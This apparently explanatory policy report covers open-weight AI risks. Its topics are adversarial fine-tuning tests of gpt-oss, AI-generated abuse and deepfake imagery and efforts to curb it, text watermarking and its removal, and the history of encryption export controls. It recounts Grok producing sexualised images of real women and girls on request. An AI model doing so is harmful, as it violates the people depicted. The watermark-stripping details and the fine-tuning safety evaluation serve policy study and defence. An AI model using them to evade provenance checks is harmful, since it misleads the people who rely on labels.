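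They compared these versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Retraining barely helped with hacking. The model scored below o3 on the competition problems, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints. Many of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which extra training in hacking did not fix.

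According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. This contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was much more demanding than checking how often the original model refuses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might have made the model more capable, for instance by restoring the deleted texts. The finding applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have since improved at hacking, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed.

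Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six models described some selection of training data for safety. None of the documentation mentioned training to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss came with a report of hostile fine-tuning before release. In May 2026, Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. As The Irish Times reported them, neither account mentioned retraining a model the way an attacker would.

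Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to the biological capabilities already available in open models. They may have overstated even that small addition, because they did not retrain the other models. But they warned against judging each release only by its marginal risk. If every developer publishes a model slightly more capable than the last, open models could become dangerous without any single release looking like a large step.

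## Can harmful AI-generated content still be moderated?

Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults are the best available test of whether harmful AI-generated content can still be moderated, because people have used downloadable image models to make them since 2022. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing the risks of such models, called this one of the first areas where AI is having "truly widespread and truly devastating impacts". Bengio and colleagues agree that the misuse is well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

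When someone makes an image with a downloaded model, no host can moderate what they make, but platforms can still moderate the image when someone spreads it. Model hubs can also act earlier by refusing to supply models built to make harmful images.

### What the counts show

The longest-running counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to search for child abuse images as well as act on reports from the public. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives the newest figure, which covers only still images: 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025.

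| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | Not given | 6,310 | Not given |

The still-image figures for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from IWF's totals. Growth has not been steady, since still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The count for the first half of 2026 is on a record pace but has not yet passed the total for 2024. IWF says several open-source video models came out in 2025 and quickly became popular with offenders. Its analysts believe some people switched from making stills to making videos, though IWF does not record this.

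The totals also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports. The average report contained about 36 images or videos in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections could change a year's total considerably. AI-generated items are undercounted too, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or attached data indicates this, as IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains. The most convincing fakes may be counted as photographs. The figures establish that the material is widespread and that video has become common, but not how much exists or how fast it is growing.

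Reports from children have also risen. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

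### Which tools offenders choose

The IWF calls open-source systems, which run offline and unmonitored, the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse images. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums (sites that hide their users' locations) advise each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. Forum users worry that a provider will keep records and that the police could trace them.

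This suggests that monitoring by hosts does deter these people, but mostly sends them elsewhere. In December 2025, the IWF found 202 specialised models available for download on one forum, including some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims. When hosted services block members of such a forum, nearly all of them probably switch to other tools, so the blocking prevents few images.

However, the finding is based on analysts' observations, and IWF gives no figure for the share of images made with each kind of tool. Dark web forums also attract people who take unusual care to stay anonymous, and IWF describes very different offenders elsewhere. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, teenagers made up more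 than 80 per cent of those arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) that affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions.

A teenager who uses an app because it takes one click may not install a model when the app disappears, so closing the app could prevent much more harm in a school than on a dark web forum. Such apps also need customers, which makes them easier to find. IWF reported that members of the public had clicked on advertisements on mainstream social media and reached chatbot sites offering criminal images of children.

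### The supply of models, and what Civitai's payment firms changed

Most people who want pictures of a particular person use a small add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) rather than retraining a whole image model. The LoRA changes the model's output without changing its original weights. Once someone has trained a LoRA on photographs of the person, anyone who loads it alongside the main model can generate new pictures of her.

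In *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the public supply of such files. They collected the records of every model on the hub Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. There were almost 35,000 of them, and users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads each.

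The researchers then examined more closely 15,349 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out versions with few downloads and judged from names and descriptions which of the rest were meant to imitate a real person. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they studied in detail, 96 per cent depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

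The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred sexual purpose from the words creators used, such as "porn" in a tag. Not every download led to a sexual picture, but one download can produce any number of pictures, and the study could not count privately shared models. Civitai already prohibited sexual images of identifiable people at the time of the study, but creators were still advertising models with obvious hints.

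Payment firms had more effect than that rule. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor withdrew because it did not want to serve a site that allowed explicit AI-generated images. Within days Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, sexual or not, and said that prospective payment partners required it. The ban covered the largest known public collection of deepfake models, which Civitai had hosted.

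Many of the banned models stayed online. The technology news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, although the two counts used different methods and more copies may have moved to private groups. Fewer of the models were publicly available, and they were harder to find, but neither count measures how many fewer pictures people made.

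The episode also shows a drawback of relying on payment firms. They act in their own commercial interests, and no court or regulator had told this one what to prohibit. Civitai's resulting ban removed harmless portraits along with models made for abuse.

### Grok: a host that could have refused

The largest known burst of such images came from a hosted system. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and girls in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and posted the result as a public reply. The same corporate group ran Grok and X, so it could have stopped the images both when Grok made them and when they spread.

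The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images may not have been illegal. Even so, the estimate amounts to nearly 190 images a minute, whereas the 15 million downloads on Civitai took more than two years.

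Regulators responded within days. The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, by which time Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. App stores also had some influence. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store.

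The general restriction therefore came a little over two weeks after the wave started and nine days after Ofcom's first contact. No regulator could ever have obtained a similar change to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. But the restriction was incomplete. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in mid and late January, after X had announced the restriction, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, including some where they had said the person did not consent.

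The Grok case also qualifies IWF's finding about tools. The forum users who avoided Grok feared that it would keep records of them, but that fear did not deter people who felt safe enough to make the requests in public. A company that hosts a model can moderate its use but may choose not to, and xAI moderated Grok only under pressure.

### What the law requires

The American Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, focuses on the spread of images. It criminalises publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The rule applies whichever model made the image, so open weights do not directly weaken it.

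Platforms had a year to prepare before the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, but a few months is too short to judge how well it works. Prosecutors have already used the criminal part of the Act against an Ohio man, who pleaded guilty in April 2026 in what they described as the first conviction under it.

Critics of the Act worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures. The Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be legal, while a platform that leaves an illegal image up risks a penalty. The duty to remove an image also applies only after a victim notices it and sends a request. At the estimated rate of the Grok wave, more than half a million new images would have appeared in 48 hours, and only a change to the model could have dealt with that volume.

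The European Union is acting against the systems that make the images. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the EU's AI Act ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The bans should most affect companies that sell nude-making apps or run a service like Grok. They are less suited to someone running a model at home, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity.

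Ordinary criminal law has to deal with people who keep AI-generated child abuse images privately, and that law varies between countries. The Internet Watch Foundation noted in March 2026 that the EU had no uniform ban on such images. A proposed directive would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute models designed to produce them, but the member states' governments wanted an exemption for some images kept for personal use. In the United States, 45 states had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images, but a federal district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of them.

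British law goes furthest in targeting the AI models themselves. It was already illegal in the UK to make, possess or distribute child abuse images, however they were made. Free Press Journal reported that the government has now also made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create such images or to distribute the adapted model, with up to five years in prison for developing one. The government's original proposal, as IWF described it, also covered possession. Such a law lets police act against someone who trades these models without posting any images. It has little effect on general image models that nobody adapted for abuse, although many of them can be misused.

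The UK has also moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test whether models can produce abuse images, which is otherwise legally risky because testing can create such images. But the IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to run these tests before releasing a model, and it wants Parliament to impose one.

Laws against users can work even when the model ran offline, if the users deal with other people. In February 2025, police from 19 countries, supported by the European police agency Europol, identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse images. IWF reports that a lack of national laws made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

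### Why matching fails on new images

Large platforms have long used matching to find abuse images without having people look at every upload. An analyst confirms that a picture is illegal, and software reduces it to a short string of digits called a hash. Platforms receive a list of these hashes, not the pictures. When a user uploads a picture, the platform calculates its hash and compares it with the list.

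An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, encode broad patterns of light and dark, which mostly survive resizing or compression. Suppose a hash has 64 digits, each a 0 or a 1. A resized copy might differ from the original in three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. A platform that treats a difference of up to eight digits as a match would catch the copy and ignore nearly all unrelated pictures.

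A newly generated picture is unrelated in this sense, even if it shows a victim whose other pictures are all on the list. No analyst has seen it, so the list does not contain its hash. Once somebody reports it, matching detects further copies as well as it would for a photograph. But a person with a model can generate a replacement in seconds. Before generative AI, offenders mostly recirculated existing images, which suited matching well.

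Platforms can instead use classifiers, programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. Because illegal images are a small share of uploads, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 100 million images a day, 1,000 of them illegal. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the illegal images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would produce 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged images would be illegal, so the platform would need staff to check them all or have to accept many wrongful removals. Provenance labels could narrow the search, but a person running a model at home can leave them out.

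New images also burden the police. The IWF says its analysts can sometimes identify a fake only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. When analysts do not recognise the victim, investigators may search for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a real child as synthetic.

### What platforms cannot reach

Platforms cannot examine pictures that a person makes for himself and keeps on his own disk. Police may find them if they seize the computer for another reason. This limit on moderation matters more for harms that don't require an audience, and survivors of child abuse describe the making of new images of them as a violation in itself. The IWF has documented free LoRAs trained on pictures of a woman it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and was abused between the ages of three and eight. Those models could still make new pictures of her even if every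 known one were taken down.

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, hides exchanges between offenders. IWF says offenders share both models and training pictures over encrypted networks with no central host that could be asked to remove them. The Take It Down Act doesn't change this, since a service cannot remove an image it cannot see. IWF supports checking pictures against known images before the sender's device encrypts them, but that check would miss new images.

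Removal also cannot undo the first viewing. Classmates may have seen and saved a fake nude long before 48 hours have passed, and a blackmailer may need to show it only to the victim. Matching can still help a blackmail victim. A child in Britain who has been sent the picture can submit it to Report Remove, which adds its hash to the list that participating platforms use to block uploads, though the blackmailer keeps his copy.

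## Can AI content be labelled when the generator is in the user's hands?

Most AI-generated content is legal, so platforms rarely have grounds to remove it, but people may still want to know that software made it. A signed record attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the content can show this, but both require whoever runs the generator to cooperate. Detectors don't require cooperation because they look for traces the generator left by accident, but they make more mistakes.

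### Records, watermarks and detectors

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the coalition of technology and media companies that wrote it. A camera or image generator that supports C2PA attaches a short history of the file and a hash, a short code computed from the picture. It signs both with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody alters the picture, the hash no longer matches. But a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites discard the record from uploads, so the resulting file looks like any other unsigned one.

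A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID, which marks text, photos, audio and video, makes small changes to a picture's pixels that a detector can still find after ordinary resizing. Plain text has no pixels and cannot carry an attached record, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic announced a text watermark for new Claude models in August 2026. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), it uses a version of SynthID's text system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the watermark does not identify the user or the conversation.

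Detectors are programs trained to tell AI-generated content from human work, for example by measuring how predictable a text's wording is. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. In OpenAI's own test, it caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If AI had written a tenth of a university's essays, the program would have flagged about three honest students for every cheat it caught. Detectors have improved since then, but a new or retrained model may leave different traces. A forger can also run a public detector on his text and rewrite it until it passes.

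### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the weights give every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. A separate sampling program then picks one, partly at random, favouring those with high scores.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple watermark for this process in 2023. Before each pick, the sampling program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose part of the vocabulary, say half, as a "green list". It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token and then picks as usual. The bonus makes no difference when only one token fits, but when several fit about equally well, the program usually picks a green one. The green list changes from one position to the next, so a reader sees no pattern.

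Someone with the key can reconstruct the green list for each position and count how many tokens fall in it. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. Suppose a text has 140. Its *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the expected count, is

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

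Chance would produce a score this high roughly once in a hundred million texts.

Short texts are harder to judge. If 35 of 50 tokens are green, the share is still 70 per cent, but *z* falls to 2.8, and about one in 300 human texts of that length would score at least as high. The EU's code of practice on labelling sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Uuk reported that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the code's drafting, gave a different reason for the threshold, saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

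Rewriting also weakens the watermark. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens, the remaining 100 should include about 70 green ones and the new 100 about 50, which again gives a *z* of 2.8. The score usually falls further, because each replacement also changes the green list for the tokens that follow it. Raschka expects that moderate to severe rephrasing with another model would remove Claude's watermark, though it might make the writing worse.

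### Why a local user can skip the watermark

All of this happens in the sampling program, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. The watermark therefore reaches every customer, including those who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, as CyberInsider reported. But people who download an open-weight model choose their own sampling program. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can take the unaltered scores from the weights and pick tokens without any bonus. This requires no technical skill, since the ordinary free programs for running models don't add a watermark unless set up to do so.

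Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark in the weights, so that any sampling program produces marked text. One way is to distil a watermarked model into a new one, which learns the same preferences for certain words. Another is to edit some of the weights directly.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested five versions of these methods on Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They set each detector to flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts by mistake. Before the model was altered, the detectors caught between 81 and 99 per cent of marked texts. Compressing the model to 4 bits per weight, as home users often do, made little difference. But ordinary fine-tuning on web text removed most of the signal, so a user could erase the watermark by accident.

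Two newer methods produce marks that last longer. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model and the detector together, and also trains the model to withstand the kind of weight change most likely to erase the mark. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits only the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into scores. It picks the green list according to the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to keep the same list. After another model had paraphrased the output, the detector still detected 91 per cent of texts from Llama 2 and 79 per cent from a similar model by Mistral.

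| Study | Change to the marked model | Marked texts detected afterwards | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 10 to 29% | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 70% (best earlier method: 48%) | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 37% (best earlier method: 23%) | 5% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 100% of news-style text, 70% of answers to instructions | 1% |

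The studies used different fine-tuning settings, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. They do show progress, but a few hours of retraining can still stop the detector from recognising much of a model's output. The exact false-alarm calculation in the worked example also doesn't work for *OpenStamp*, because its detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model, and the normal result for unmarked text varies with who or what wrote it.

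More thorough training might help. Gloaguen and colleagues taught the watermark to a small, older model using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they could detect 84 per cent of its output, compared with 73 per cent after the shorter training. They thought the gain was often too small and the method expensive for large models.

Even a watermark that nobody could remove would cover only the models that have one. *OpenStamp* works only if the developer keeps the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions of the layer could subtract one from the other and find the mark. It cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public, and anyone who wants unmarked text can use such a model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance measures in the documentation of 16 prominent open models, though they caution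 that a developer may use a measure without reporting it.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Professional users must also visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has properly reviewed. Hamit (2026) reported in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that checking only spelling and grammar does not count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

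The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a company that gives away an image generator must make it mark its output. But this duty applies to providers of AI systems, and a developer who publishes only weights may not be providing a system. The Act also exempts personal use from labelling.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the law. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes its approach as multi-layered, including digitally signed metadata. By late September, the European Commission listed 95 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. The list did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, xAI, Stability AI or Hugging Face. Companies that don't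 sign must still obey the law, and they have to show that their own methods work.

A host that watermarks voluntarily can lose customers to hosts that don't, and the law may solve this problem. OpenAI had earlier dropped plans to watermark ChatGPT's text after a survey found that almost 30 per cent of users would use it less if it did, Search Engine Journal reported. If every large host has to add a watermark, customers have less reason to switch from one host to another, although they can still switch to a downloaded model.

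China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the EU's. They require services to add visible labels to content that could mislead people, as well as a hidden record in the file. Platforms must check uploads for that record and tell viewers when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. A service may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a log for at least six months. These rules give the government several points of control inside China, but a downloaded Chinese model running abroad does not automatically add the hidden record.

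California has gone further in regulating the sites that distribute models. Under AB 853, as enacted in October 2025, sites that offer models for download may not knowingly supply a generative system from January 2027 unless it adds the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act, SB 942. That act covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a free tool to detect it. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the disclosure working. AB 853 delayed these duties to August 2026. It also requires large platforms to show users any standard provenance data they find, starting in January 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras must offer buyers the option of recording where a picture came from.

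The rule for download sites could make unmarked generators harder to find, though users could still switch off the disclosures. It is unclear how a site would apply the rule to model weights offered on their own, since the program that runs the weights usually adds the disclosure.

### How often AI content actually gets a label

Independent tests done before the EU duty took effect found low compliance. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only a minority. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

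Companies' own figures are larger but less informative. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, Hamit reported. That figure does not show what share of AI-generated videos TikTok catches without an estimate of how many went untagged.

### What a label proves

A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model helped produce the content, but it does not show that the content is false or that a human contributed little. According to Axios's *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), a press release that a person wrote and Claude only tidied could carry the mark. People can also forge some watermarks to make genuine content look synthetic.

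A signed record can show that a file came from a particular source and has not changed since. If a newspaper signed its photographs, readers could check whether a picture came from it. Open-weight models don't weaken this check, because a forger who imitates a picture still needs the newspaper's private key to produce its signature. But a valid signature does not show that the newspaper was right, and a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen.

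A missing label proves very little. The content may be genuine, it may have lost its label when it was uploaded, or it may come from a generator that adds none. Widespread labelling can also make deceptive content more convincing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a feed of 1,000 pictures contains 600 photographs, 380 harmless AI pictures and 20 AI pictures meant to deceive. Hosts mark 95 per cent of the harmless AI pictures, while the deceivers use local models and mark nothing. Of the 639 unmarked pictures, 39, or about 6 per cent, are AI-generated. Viewers who learn from experience that unmarked pictures are usually real will be right, but an unmarked picture is more likely to be deceptive (20 of 639, or 3.1 per cent) than a picture chosen at random from the whole feed (2 per cent).

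*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found a similar effect with false news headlines. When only some carried a warning, people thought the others more accurate than when none did. Platforms could reduce the danger by telling users that an unlabelled picture is of unknown origin, though users may ignore a notice that appears on most of what they see.

Labels also help only when the harm depends on deception. A fake nude can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is AI-generated.

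## What happened when governments tried to control encryption?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, although anyone with a modem could copy the software. Its rules kept most web users on weak encryption for several years, but it did lose control of the programs. Opponents of restrictions on open AI models often cite this outcome as evidence that governments cannot control software.

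### From military equipment to free download

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were armed forces. The United States put it on the Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Banks began to need encryption in the 1960s to protect money transfers. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, officials were discussing the "problem" of private encryption by the end of the 1970s.

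In 1991 a bill before the US Senate included a non-binding resolution in favour of government access to encrypted messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, feared that it would lead to a law forcing manufacturers to build "trap doors" into their products. He wrote and released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, before the Senate defeated the measure, according to *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (Zimmermann, 1996). He gave it to friends, who uploaded the program and its source code to the internet that June, and it soon reached other countries.

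Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993 about a possible breach of the export rules. A grand jury began hearing evidence, and prosecutors demanded his email records. Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private* observed that the attention only made PGP more desirable. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book, because the government treated printed code more leniently than code on a disk. Prosecutors announced on 11 January 1996 that they had dropped the case, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. The investigation disrupted Zimmermann's life for three years, but PGP stayed in circulation.

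### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government offered the Clipper chip as an alternative to programs like PGP. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip for telephones, and it encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow, so investigators with legal authority could listen in.

Each call encrypted with the US government's Clipper chip carried a 128-bit record with the information needed to recover the key. To stop people from sending a false record, the receiving chip checked a 16-bit code inside it and rejected the call if the code was wrong. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze pointed out that a 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate false records until one passed by chance. The call would still be encrypted, but the government could not use the record to recover the key.

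Few people wanted the Clipper chip. The US government tried to persuade manufacturers to adopt it but never made it compulsory, and critics noted that foreign companies could sell phones without it. The only significant buyer was the Department of Justice. The chip was defunct by 1996, although officials kept pressing companies to build similar access into software.

### Weaker browsers for foreigners

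Export licences had more effect on commercial software. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export some products with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore produced an American version that kept all 128 bits of its key secret and an international version that revealed 88 of them, leaving 40 secret.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a single modern computer can try them all in days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ (2⁸⁸) times as many. Americans were entitled to the 128-bit version, but getting it was so inconvenient that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the 40-bit one.

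### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student in California. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials answered that he needed one for his academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in plain English, and he sued.

In May 1999 a divided federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence before publication restrained speech. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application reached the President, and barred courts from reviewing refusals. Fletcher also found evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence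 applications.

The court withdrew the opinion later that year to rehear the case with a larger panel, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The opinion relied on people being able to read source code, so its reasoning may not extend to model weights.

By then the government had been retreating for several years. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery, another form of government access, by the end of 1998. The government later dropped that condition. On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department issued rules that let companies export much stronger products after a review and made an exception for publicly available source code. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century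 and the 21st* that industry saw the new rules as a victory. Lawsuits, the availability of strong foreign software and companies' fear of losing sales had all contributed to the change. Some controls survived, including licence requirements for military encryption equipment.

### Did the controls fail?

Export controls failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports that PGP was available in ten foreign languages by September 1992. In a blog post on AI, Corgea, which sells software security tools, draws the usual lesson that determined adversaries will get the technology anyway, so export rules mainly burden the people who obey them.

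But officials also had a more modest aim, which was to delay the spread and use of strong cryptography. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that had consulted senior officials, lists this as one of the two main purposes of the export controls. The controls were more successful at this. An agency that intercepts messages on a large scale benefits when most people use weak encryption, even if a careful minority uses PGP. Netscape's weak international version was therefore a partial success for the controls, although it also exposed ordinary users to other eavesdroppers.

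Governments influenced technical standards too. Engineers who worked on GSM, the European standard for mobile phones, later said Britain had insisted on weaker encryption than the 128-bit keys originally proposed. One said a British delegate had told him this would make eavesdropping easier for the secret service. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that more than 80 per cent of mobile phones worldwide still used weak encryption, or none, for at least some calls.

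It is hard to say how long the American rules delayed strong encryption by default. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016, 16 years after the main restrictions ended. The rules can't explain all of that wait. PGP, for example, was awkward to use, and both correspondents had to install it. The best evidence that the rules caused delay comes from web browsers in the second half of the 1990s.

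### What weak encryption cost later

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on how to encrypt the connection, using a protocol called SSL or its successor, TLS. Because of the export rules, the designers of these protocols included deliberately weak options, known as export-grade encryption. Many servers kept supporting these options long after 2000 so that old software could connect.

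In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, could intercept the browser's request and change it to ask for export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a weak 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking one such key at about $100.

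Logjam, which researchers announced that May, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for a browser and a server to agree on a key. Its security depends on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. For *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on calculations for each of two 512-bit primes. After that they could break individual connections in a median of 70 seconds. Ninety-two per cent of the popular sites that still offered this export option used one of the two primes.

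Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to count the servers still vulnerable to FREAK. The table also includes DROWN, a related attack from 2016 that exploited an obsolete version of SSL that included export-grade options.

| Flaw | Servers counted | Vulnerable at first | Vulnerable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% after a week, 1.8% after a year |
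| FREAK | Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% after a week |
| Logjam | Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% | Not given |
| Logjam | Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 3.4% | Not given |
| DROWN | All secure web servers | 33% | 28% after 25 days |

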